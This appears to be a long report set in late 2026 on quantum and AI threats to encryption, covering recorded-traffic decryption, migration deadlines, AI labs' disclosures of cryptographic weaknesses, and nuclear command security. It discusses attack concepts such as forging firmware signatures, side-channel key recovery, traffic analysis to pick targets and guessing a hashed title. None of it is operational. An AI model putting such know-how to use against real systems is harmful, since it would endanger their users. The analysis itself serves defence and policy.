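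How much work it takes to decrypt recorded traffic depends on how the two sides agreed on their key. In an older method, the browser encrypts a secret with the website's long-term RSA key, so breaking that one key opens every recorded connection that relied on it. Newer connections get a property called forward secrecy from one-time keys, so an attacker has to run Shor's algorithm again for almost every connection. The current web protocol, TLS 1.3, dropped the older method, so the oldest recordings often take the least work to decrypt. TLS 1.3 accounts for more than 93% of connections to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites.

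Some software can force the attacker to do more work. SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers, lets the two computers agree on a completely new key partway through a connection. In tests by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, changing keys frequently meant an attacker would need 37 quantum runs to read a 5-megabyte transfer, while the recording grew by only 2.1%. An attacker who wanted only the first few kilobytes, which may include a password, would still need just one run.

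### Which secrets last, and who is recording them

Most recorded traffic would be worthless by the time anyone could read it, because passwords and troop positions change. But Blanco-Romero and colleagues put the useful life of financial audits at more than 7 years, of classified communications at more than 25, and of health records at 25 to 50. Revealing an informant's name can be dangerous for as long as the informant lives, and a weapon's design matters for as long as the weapon is in service.

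States have in the past stored messages they could not yet read. Between 1943 and 1980, American codebreakers in the Venona project worked on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. Their work helped expose the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy years after he passed on atomic secrets. Rules leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 allowed the US National Security Agency (NSA) to keep encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for code-breaking. The rules are good evidence that at least one state keeps such messages, though they contain no mention of a plan to use a quantum computer.

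The public evidence about Russia and China is weaker. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes two suspicious detours of internet traffic. In June 2019, a faulty routing announcement by a Swiss data centre sent traffic for several large European mobile networks through China Telecom for more than two hours. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom drew in traffic meant for Google, Amazon, Facebook and others for about an hour. Both could have been configuration errors, and neither shows that anyone stored the traffic.

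American officials word the accusation carefully. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 refers to "the risk of adversaries collecting" information now and decrypting it later (Federal Register, 2026). A passive tap leaves no trace, so the lack of public proof is weak evidence either way. Governments can reasonably plan as if rivals are recording, but nobody outside the agencies knows how much those rivals have stored or whether they chose the right traffic.

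### Forged signatures

A quantum computer could also work out a private signing key from the matching public key. Whoever controlled the computer could then sign a false software update or pose as someone else on a network. Forgery can begin only once such a machine exists, so replacing today's signature methods before then would prevent it, whereas the machine could still decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. Someone who recorded a login in 2026 and worked out the key in 2035, for example, might find that the system no longer accepted it. A forger could still put an old date on a new document, so people who rely on old signed contracts will need separate proof of when the parties signed them.

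Signatures take longer to fix than secrecy, which is a reason not to leave them until later. In a March 2026 presentation, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, Stern (2026) of the NSA compares the two. Secrecy improves with each device that an organisation upgrades. A connection is safe if both ends are upgraded, so with 99% of devices upgraded, about 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of connections are safe. With half of them upgraded, the figure is 25%. New signatures give almost no protection until the upgrade is complete. If 1% of devices still have old credentials that the network accepts, an attacker can forge one and pose as that device to all the others. To prevent this, the organisation has to cancel the old credentials, which it can't do until every device has a new one.

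Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, is even more urgent. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that manufacturers often can't change how a device checks firmware signatures once the device is in service. If a quantum computer later breaks RSA, a device sold today with an RSA check might accept forged firmware for the rest of its life.

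### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who also runs the expert survey on quantum timelines, reduced the problem of recorded traffic to one line. Let x be the number of years a secret has to last, y the number of years until migration is complete, and z the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. Some secrets are exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an organisation has secrets that must last 25 years (x = 25). It finishes migrating at the end of 2034 (y = 8), and a rival's machine starts work at the beginning of 2035 (z = 8). Then x + y is 33, far more than z. Messages sent from 2010 to 2034 are exposed while they are still sensitive, with less than a year of sensitivity left for those from 2010 and more than 24 years for those from 2034.

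The length of the exposed period is the left side minus the right, here 25 years. Seventeen of those years, 2010 to 2026, have already passed, and no migration can protect what a rival recorded then. Finishing the migration four years early, at the end of 2030, would protect only messages sent from 2031 to 2034.

For secrets that must last only five years, the same dates expose messages from 2030 to 2034. That period is still in the future, so the organisation could protect all of it by finishing the migration at the end of 2029. Faster migration can therefore protect all of the short-lived secrets but only some of the long-lived ones. The long-lived ones should still move first, because each year of delay exposes more messages that will stay sensitive for decades. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute,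 gives the same advice in its October 2026 guidance.

The inequality gives the worst case. It assumes that the rival recorded the message, kept it, and considers it worth decrypting with a quantum computer.

### Deadlines and adoption

NIST finished its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post quantum encryption standards* lists them as ML-KEM and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which scramble data into a short fingerprint, rather than lattices.

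Most of the deadlines fall between 2029 and 2035:

| Who has to migrate | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Full migration | 2029 |
| US agencies, for their most sensitive systems | New key exchange, then new signatures | End of 2030, end of 2031 |
| US national security systems | New purchases, then all systems | 2027, 2031 |
| Australia | Full migration | 2030 |
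| European Union | High-risk uses, then as many others as possible | End of 2030, 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority systems, then the rest | 2031, 2035 |
| Canada | Priority systems, then the rest | 2031, 2035 |

The executive order sets the deadlines for US agencies, subject to available funding. National security systems, which include military networks and weapons, follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0. It requires the strongest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, along with AES-256. The 2027 and 2031 dates are defaults, and some types of equipment may get different ones.

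NIST will also phase out the old methods, under a plan that Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) set out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which broadly means that users may keep using them at their own risk. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that a full ban follows after 2035. The migration in the worked example above ends in 2034, so it would meet that final date but still leave 25 years of messages exposed.

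China is developing its own quantum-resistant algorithms. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a summary by the mobile industry's trade body, lists China as being at the planning stage, with a call for submissions that ran from October 2025 to June 2026. NIST took about eight years to go from its call for proposals to finished standards. China can learn from that work and will probably move faster, but if it waits for its own standards before migrating, its messages could stay exposed for longer than American ones. If its algorithms rest on different mathematics, a flaw in ML-KEM might not affect them.

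The best measurements of progress come from the web. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM. The share was just over half in late 2025. It rose quickly largely because a few companies could update browsers and servers without asking users to do anything.

The 70% figure is a poor guide to the rest of the migration. It covers key exchange but not signatures, and only on the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. It includes a lot of traffic with no intelligence value and excludes most of the private networks, factory controls and military equipment that governments worry about, which take a long time to update. NIST says that the federal deadlines "leave little margin".

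### Insurance against a failed standard

AI has found weaknesses in HAWK and in structured lattices, so relying on a single replacement is risky. One precaution is a hybrid, in which the two sides agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then mix both into the final key. An attacker has to break both methods. If someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on ordinary computers, the elliptic curve still protects the connection until a quantum computer arrives, and ML-KEM still protects it if the quantum computer comes first. Most of Cloudflare's ML-KEM traffic already uses hybrids. NIST's guidance allows them for sensitive systems, though they take more computing.

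This common hybrid would not help against a practical version of Anthropic's lattice attack. That attack needs a quantum computer, and a machine large enough to run it could almost certainly break the elliptic curve too. Protecting against it requires combining two quantum-resistant methods with different mathematics, such as ML-KEM and a scheme based on error-correcting codes. CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, recommended this after the lattice papers appeared, and also told organisations to use the highest security level their systems support.

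Another precaution is to build systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. NIST (2025) calls this crypto agility and defines it as the ability to change algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. Agility protects only future messages. If ML-KEM fails in 2032, an agile company can switch within days, but its rivals keep everything they recorded before the switch. A hybrid would have protected those recordings too. Agility is more useful for signatures, because an organisation can avoid any loss by cancelling the broken keys in time.

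The NSA says in its FAQ that it has no current plans to add later NIST standards to CNSA 2.0, because more algorithms make it harder for equipment to work together. Keeping the list short should speed up the migration, and the version of ML-KEM that CNSA 2.0 requires is the one that would be hardest to break with Anthropic's attack. But CNSA 2.0 has no second quantum-resistant method for key exchange, although it does have hash-based alternatives for signing firmware.

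Neither precaution helps if a device leaks its key. Mothukuri and Parizi describe neural networks that recovered an AES key from a single measurement of a chip's power consumption, and similar single-measurement attacks exist on the scheme that became ML-KEM. These attacks usually require the attacker to get close to the device, so they are more of a threat to a captured radio than to an archive of recorded traffic.

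### Would the first state to decrypt gain a decisive advantage?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020) that an intelligence advantage depends on organisations as well as machines. Even with a code-breaking quantum computer, an agency would have to collect the right messages, work out what they mean, and keep its success secret for long enough to use it. Lindsay therefore disputes the common view that the first owner of such a computer could read everything and dominate its rivals.

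The owner of a quantum computer that can break the old encryption can read only the traffic it has recorded and whatever its rivals still send under that encryption. If a rival finishes migrating in 2031 and the computer arrives in 2035, the newest readable message will be about four years old. It might reveal an informant or a flaw in a weapon, but it won't contain the rival's current orders.

Early machines would also take a long time to work through the archive. Alice & Bob estimates that breaking one elliptic-curve key would take 61.8 minutes, so one machine could break about 8,500 keys a year. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate very roughly that the world makes ten trillion connections a day, so an agency that recorded 1% of them would store about 100 billion daily. If each connection has its own key, as with forward secrecy, a million such machines would need nearly twelve years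 to decrypt one day's recordings.

The need to hide that it has broken an adversary's encryption limits how freely a state can act on the messages it decrypts. During the Second World War, Britain restricted the use of decrypted German messages because an unexplained success might have led Germany to change its ciphers. A modern target that suspected a break could switch to quantum-resistant encryption, or keep the old channel open and send false messages through it.

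The advantage would be greatest if a state secretly built a machine before its rivals had migrated. It could then read some current messages and forge signatures, and the victims would have no obvious reason to speed up their migration. In 2023, Bernstein gave even odds to a secret machine in 2029, which would be before most of the deadlines in the table. The advantage could matter a great deal in a negotiation or a war. Whether it would be decisive depends on which systems the rival had left exposed, and the owner would still have to choose a few thousand connections to target out of billions.

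### AI and the decrypted archive

Lindsay wrote when people still had to do most of the analysis, and AI has changed that part of the argument. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,600 years to read a terabyte of decrypted text. A language model would process the same text as about 250 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would cost $25,000 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million. The model could also translate the messages and follow one person's name across decades of them.

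However, AI can read messages faster than an early quantum computer can decrypt them, so decryption would limit how much a state with one machine could read. Blanco-Romero and colleagues assume that a typical connection carries about 2 megabytes. At that size, 8,500 connections a year would total 17 gigabytes, which the model in this example could read for less than $500.

In that situation, AI is more useful before decryption, when it can help choose which connections to break. The sender, receiver, time and amount of data are often visible even when the content is not, and machine learning can use the timing and size of packets to guess what a connection contains. Defenders can make this harder, for example by using Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the name of the website and works best when many sites share the same servers.

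When one key opens a large archive, as with the older use of RSA, the bottleneck is reading the messages. Even if an early quantum computer broke only a hundred or so RSA keys a year, a single key might open years of messages to a ministry's mail server. Human analysts could read only a small part of them, but AI could read them all. Combining quantum computing and AI would therefore add most in this case to what either could do alone.

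Even then, people would have to check many of the AI's results. Suppose an archive holds 10 million messages, of which 100 matter, and an AI finds 99% of the important ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would return 99 important messages and about 10,000 false alarms. A small team could check those in a few weeks but could never read all 10 million. An agency that acted on the AI's list without checking it would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

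AI might make a codebreaking success easier to hide. Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, employed nearly 10,000 people at its peak, and each of them could have given the secret away. An agency that used AI for most of the reading would need to tell far fewer people. AI also makes deception easier, because a state that suspects its encryption has been broken can generate convincing false messages in any quantity. It can do this only once it becomes suspicious, so messages recorded years earlier may be more trustworthy than live traffic.

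## The encryption alarm of November and December 2026

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that AI companies had broken the encryption that protects the internet. The companies and the US government took about ten days to explain which parts were true, and they have kept some of the answer secret.

The rumour mixed up two sets of findings. One was Anthropic's attack on structured lattices, which it published on 30 November. The attack needs a quantum computer and would be impractical even with one. The other was a group of weaknesses in encryption already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had found these separately and reported them to the US government, and neither company has published them.

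### Two weeks of rumour

Anthropic privately shared the lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to their review group, CIRG. On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas professor and former OpenAI researcher, wrote about the matter on a blog. His main point, according to Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026), was that both companies were probably withholding advances in cryptography that neither had confirmed.

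Two days later Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, imagined a phone call from a financial newsletter asking whether the companies had broken RSA. Aaronson answered that there was specific information that the companies would soon release a major theoretical result, which put no deployed system in imminent danger. Aaronson had also heard "endless rumors" of more dangerous breaks. These included nothing specific, but Aaronson took them seriously because earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics had been correct.

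Both parts of the post proved correct, but many readers saw it as scaremongering. Aaronson later described hundreds of hostile messages and a demand that the university fire him. Other people who knew something could see that they would risk similar treatment if they spoke up.

The next sign was the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on 29 November. Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Chris Peikert of Michigan. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. The group is independent, which Kanchwala's headline, *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, emphasizes. But its launch web page promised a "forthcoming statement" on an unnamed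 subject, which made people more suspicious. The cryptographer Tommaso Gagliardoni, a harsh critic of the secrecy, also mentions a leaked change to the website of an invitation-only workshop at MIT.

The secret came out on 30 November through an elementary mistake. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash, or fingerprint, of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Nobody can reverse a hash, but anyone can guess a title, hash it and check whether the two hashes match. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched. Gagliardoni (2026) points out in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger* that cryptographers should know better than to publish the plain hash of something so easy to guess. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have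 prevented the leak.

Anthropic published the paper a few hours later, and CIRG's assessment followed the same day. Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic had not released it once the rumours began, since the paper endangered nobody.

Many security experts then concluded that there had been nothing to worry about. Gagliardoni dismissed the affair as a "nothingburger" in a post dated 2 December, the same day the US government disclosed that there was something else.

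### The official statements of 2 and 3 December

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement, posted on the NSA's website, that American companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Their current assessment, made in consultation with the companies, was that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies did not name any company, algorithm or method.

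The agencies write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. The US government uses this term for the latest models, and it does not mean that a machine has surpassed people at all intellectual work.

The NSA also issued an advisory telling the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the NSA as describing "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency presented these as a danger in addition to the one from quantum computers. It also stated as fact that adversaries are "already collecting" encrypted information to decrypt later, which is blunter than the executive order's reference to a risk.

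According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. Both can be true. An attack that only a rich state could afford, against a few valuable keys, would be significant without being widespread, as would one that needed another year of work. But readers could not tell which of these the agencies meant, or whether two offices had chosen their words separately.

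In guidance accompanying the advisory, the NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods not approved for government use, some of which are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The agency suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap for equipment that cannot yet change. It did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods on the list, and it left the lattice-based standards in place.

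On the same day, a group of large technology companies endorsed the government's call. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, names eight of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counts nine, and Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) identifies the ninth as Meta. In a two-sentence statement, the companies said they support the guidance, want migration "as soon as possible", and are helping customers and governments with it. They gave no deadline and no reason for the hurry.

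Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies had joined the call by 3 December. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

In a short statement late on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and "remains confident" in its quantum-resistant standards. It told organisations to speed up their migration, starting with high-risk systems, and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, so the dates of 2030 and 2035 may be brought forward. NIST's confidence seems to concern only the published lattice papers. The statement did not mention the private disclosures, and Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, criticised the omission the next day.

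### A theoretical break and a usable one

Without details, people looked for clues in what insiders did and wrote. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the most prominent attempts.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume it affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and considered the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

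Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the secret discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. The inference is somewhat plausible, because an agency that knew of a general attack on RSA would be unlikely to recommend RSA with longer keys, even as a stopgap. However, none of the listed methods were approved for national security systems in the first place, so the NSA could have produced the same list by copying its existing rules.

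Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, a NIST-approved elliptic curve used across much of the internet. This is hearsay, and Schneier added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people.

That difference matters a great deal here. The best published attack by ordinary computers on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would generally call the curve broken if someone found an attack that was clearly faster, even if nobody could ever run it. At a billion billion steps a second, the times would be:

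| Steps needed | Running time |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (the intended strength) | About ten trillion years |
| 2^110 | About 41 million years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About 14 days |

Cryptographers would call each of the last three rows a break, so "P-256 is broken" could describe any of them, but only the last would let anyone read messages. An attack of 2^100 steps would still be a good reason to hurry, because further improvements might follow, yet the agencies could truthfully deny an immediate and widespread threat. These figures are illustrations, since nobody outside the small group of insiders knows how many steps the real attack takes or even whether it concerns P-256.

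The lattice papers had caused much less difficulty of this kind. Once Anthropic released them, cryptographers could read the proofs, and CIRG could publish an estimate of the cost. For the unpublished weaknesses, outsiders had no algorithm to judge and had to judge the reliability of Prince, Joyce and Schneier's unnamed source. Soghoian understood that those who knew had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they talked. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right about the public evidence, but because the technical details were secret, one would expect no public evidence whether or not AI had done so.

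### The explanation of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the government had been referring to their discoveries. In a joint statement, the companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software patch can remove them. They do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

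This cleared up the confusion between the two sets of findings, but it did not settle which methods have weaknesses, how much easier an attack has become, whether it needs a quantum computer, or whether the two companies found the same thing. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that it is also unclear whether the discoveries break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

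Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions may be more informative than their reassurances. Both companies have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems will finish sooner. Migrating early is expensive, and they would be unlikely to do it for a finding they considered unimportant. But they also had other reasons to hurry, because they hold model weights and customer data that foreign intelligence services want, and they had just urged everyone else to move quickly. Their haste suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously, but not that an attack is ready to use.

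The market reaction on the day of the statement was small. A practical attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve would let a thief forge payments. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin's price rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back by mid-afternoon. The brief rise is consistent with relief that no attack was imminent, but bitcoin often moves that much for no clear reason. The price is also poor evidence about the curve's security because the traders knew no more than anyone else.

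### Early publication and private warning

Including the attack on HAWK, AI companies had by then handled three sets of findings in three ways:

| Finding | Who heard first | When the public heard | Method published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Its designers, in June | July | Yes |
| Structured lattices | Several cryptographers, on 16 November, and the US government | 30 November | Yes |
| Weaknesses in current encryption | The US government, on an undisclosed date | 2 December | No |

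Early publication lets anyone check the result and warns every user at the same time. It worked well for HAWK and the lattice attack, but these were easy cases because no product used HAWK and nobody could run the attack. If the unpublished weaknesses led to a practical attack, publishing the method would give it to criminals and intelligence services years before most organisations could replace the affected encryption. Even if a published method is impractical, others can try to improve it.

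A private warning gives defenders time, but only until someone else finds the same flaw. Suppose the chance of this is 5% each month. The chance that someone finds it is then 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%, over the seven months to the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have migrated. It rises to about 92% over the 49 months to the end of 2030, when US agencies must have new key exchange in their most sensitive systems. With a monthly chance of 1%, the figures are 7% and 39%. Secrecy can therefore protect an organisation that moves within months, but it is too unreliable for one that waits for the official deadlines.

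Nobody knows the real monthly chance. It may well be closer to 5% than to 1%, because two companies found weaknesses separately within "recent months" and two models had found different flaws in HAWK within weeks of each other. The companies argue that American laboratories are not the only ones, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

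Secrecy also does harm while it lasts. Soghoian's main fear is that a panicked migration, without years of planning and testing, will take important systems down. A vague warning makes this more likely, because an organisation that doesn't know which method is weak can't decide what to replace first and would have trouble convincing a sceptical finance department.

Another drawback is that the first people to hear may have reasons to keep quiet. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses and was using them. There is no public evidence of either, and only people with access to classified information could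 answer.

Under an intermediate policy, the companies would name the weak methods and roughly estimate the resources the attack needs, but withhold the details. Google did something similar with its secret elliptic-curve circuit. The companies could also recover the key to a public challenge, as Anthropic did with HAWK, if their attack is practical at a small enough size. Either would have ended much of the speculation. But attackers could use a precise warning to decide where to look. An outside researcher matched Google's circuit within about two months, and DeBono needed only a hash and two AI models to discover the title of a secret paper. Such a policy might delay attackers by months, though probably not years.

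Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The proposals include security clearances for people who do sensitive work and limits on how commercial users can use AI models to find weaknesses. They would also give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The story relies on two unnamed people.

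According to the summary of the Reuters story in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had already paused its work in October and Google had nearly stopped its research in November, both at the NSA's request. The Information had reported a pause at OpenAI on 30 November. If the secret findings prompted Anthropic's pause, the government had known about them for at least a month before it warned the public. But the HAWK attack or the new elliptic-curve circuits could equally have prompted the pause.

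Industry and independent experts responded that such controls would harm national security, according to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. The headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, objects that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, since foreign laboratories would continue their work, but a weaker one to a delay of a few months that defenders used to migrate. Giving the NSA a first look would also leave other countries dependent on what one intelligence agency chose to tell them.

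### How a rival state might read the signals

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses to the US government and mention no other government. Private companies had the knowledge first, then one nuclear-armed state. Other states, including US allies and rivals, learned from press releases that it existed. No CIRG member lists a Chinese or Russian institution, so those two governments had no obvious channel to an expert who had seen even the lattice results early.

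Analysts in Beijing or Moscow would presumably want to know whether the United States could already read their governments' messages. The American reassurance would probably help them little, because Washington would be about as likely to give it whether or not it had a usable attack. Suppose they start with a 10% suspicion that it does. They think Washington would deny an immediate threat 95% of the time if the attack was only theoretical, and 90% of the time if it was usable, in order to hide it. After the denial, their suspicion should fall only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.855), or about 9.5%.

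The NSA's advisory is ambiguous evidence about whether the United States had a secret attack. The order to protect American military networks faster suggests a real danger, and perhaps knowledge of what an attack can do. But a state that hoped to exploit a secret attack for years would want its targets to feel safe, and the NSA warned publicly and recommended standards that foreign governments can adopt. A suspicious analyst could reply that the United States had a head start of unknown length and was withholding which methods to replace first.

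American readers may recognise "Super Intelligence" as a bureaucratic label, but people reading a translation could also think that three security agencies using the phrase in a warning about code-breaking were announcing a new strategic capability. The reported request to stop research could seem to confirm this, since governments also restrict research when they want to keep a weapon to themselves.

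The safest response for such a government would be to assume the worst about its older encryption and replace it, which would harm no one. It might also start a crash programme to find the same weaknesses with its own models, or stop trusting some of its channels during a confrontation, when it most needs to communicate. By Acton's point about perception, a state would have reason to do all of this even if the secret attack takes 40,000 years to run. The United States could lower the risk by telling rivals privately which methods to abandon, but it would lose any intelligence value the weaknesses have, and the rivals would still have to decide whether to believe it.

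## Nuclear command systems and forces: what AI and quantum technology could expose

A government that no longer trusts its encryption will worry most about its nuclear forces, which deter a rival only if enough of them can survive an attack and receive an order to retaliate. AI and quantum technology could reveal where the weapons are or interfere with the messages that control them, but these dangers come from different machines. A code-breaking quantum computer can decrypt messages, while a quantum sensor, which doesn't need a quantum computer to work, might detect a submarine's magnetic field. AI can help with both tasks.

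### Warning, consultation, authentication and delivery

A nuclear command system has to warn leaders of an attack, let them consult, prove that an order is genuine and get it to the forces. It may have less than 30 minutes, roughly the time a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the American system in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. They said it consists of more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars that track the missiles, and fixed and mobile command posts that connect the president to the forces.

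Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* gives a longer list of functions, which includes planning, cancelling an order, disabling a weapon, and training, maintaining and supplying the forces.

A nuclear command system should deliver every genuine order and reject every false one, but these aims conflict. A stricter check makes forgery harder, but it also makes a crew more likely to reject a real order, perhaps because one character arrived garbled. Andrew Fishberg argues in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) that AI in such a system would need guarantees about its worst behaviour. Good average performance is not enough, because a rare error could start a war.

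The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) notes that the American system is moving from analogue to digital equipment, a change that has attracted less study than the new missiles and bombers. Digital equipment will probably use more public-key encryption, at least for logins and software updates.

### Public keys, shared keys and sealed codes

Governments keep the details of their nuclear ciphers secret, so outsiders can only infer which kind of encryption each function uses. The table's entries are rough inferences from what each function needs, and countries may differ.

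| Function | Likely protection | What a break of RSA or elliptic curves might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Shared keys on dedicated links, public-key signatures on software | A route for false software that corrupts or delays data |
| Consultation | Public-key methods for setting up some calls | What leaders and allies are saying, or a chance to impersonate them |
| Authenticating an order | Sealed codes and shared keys | Probably little |
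| Reaching the forces | Shared keys loaded in advance | Probably little, unless new keys travel under public-key encryption |
| Maintenance and supply | Ordinary network security | Schedules, faults and some locations |

According to published accounts of American procedure, the president proves their identity with a code from a card, and a launch crew compares part of the order with a code from a sealed packet in a safe. Such a code can be random, with no public key from which to calculate it, so Shor's algorithm cannot recover it. A code of eight characters, each a letter or a digit, would have about 2.8 trillion possibilities. Grover's search would not help either, because it has to test guesses inside the quantum computer, and the crew's code can be checked only against the packet in the safe.

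Symmetric encryption also suits nuclear forces because the users are few and known in advance, so a submarine's crew can load the keys before leaving port. The sender can use the shared key to calculate a short tag for each message, which lets the crew check that nobody without the key wrote or altered it. The encryption and tags can resist quantum computers if the keys are long enough, but they don't protect against a spy who copies the key.

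Public-key methods are more useful where many devices and people join and leave a network, as with software updates or calls between governments. The NSA's migration rules for national security systems imply that some American military networks use these methods, but the rules do not show whether any launch order depends on them. Such dependence would matter a great deal if, for example, a command post received its supposedly safe AES keys over a link protected by RSA.

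Breaking RSA would not by itself let an outsider launch a missile. The outsider would have to get a message onto a military channel, encrypt it with the current shared key and include the right sealed code. At least two crew members would then have to accept the message and act on it. Breaking RSA would not accomplish any of these steps if the keys and codes had been delivered by hand.

To block an order, an attacker who can read it must still jam the radio signal, destroy the transmitters or disable the computers that handle the message. Breaking public-key cryptography could help disable the computers, because the attacker could forge the signature on a malicious software update. They would still need a way to deliver the update to a closely guarded network.

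Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would face several networks that run different software, and would probably have to keep access to them for a long time without being noticed. They couldn't test the attack on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war. The accuracy of a simulation would depend on how much they knew about a highly secret system.

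Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may instruct the commander to fire if the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter is kept in a safe on board, so neither hacking nor quantum codebreaking can reveal its contents. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the leadership. Such a system makes an attack on command less attractive, but an error could be disastrous.

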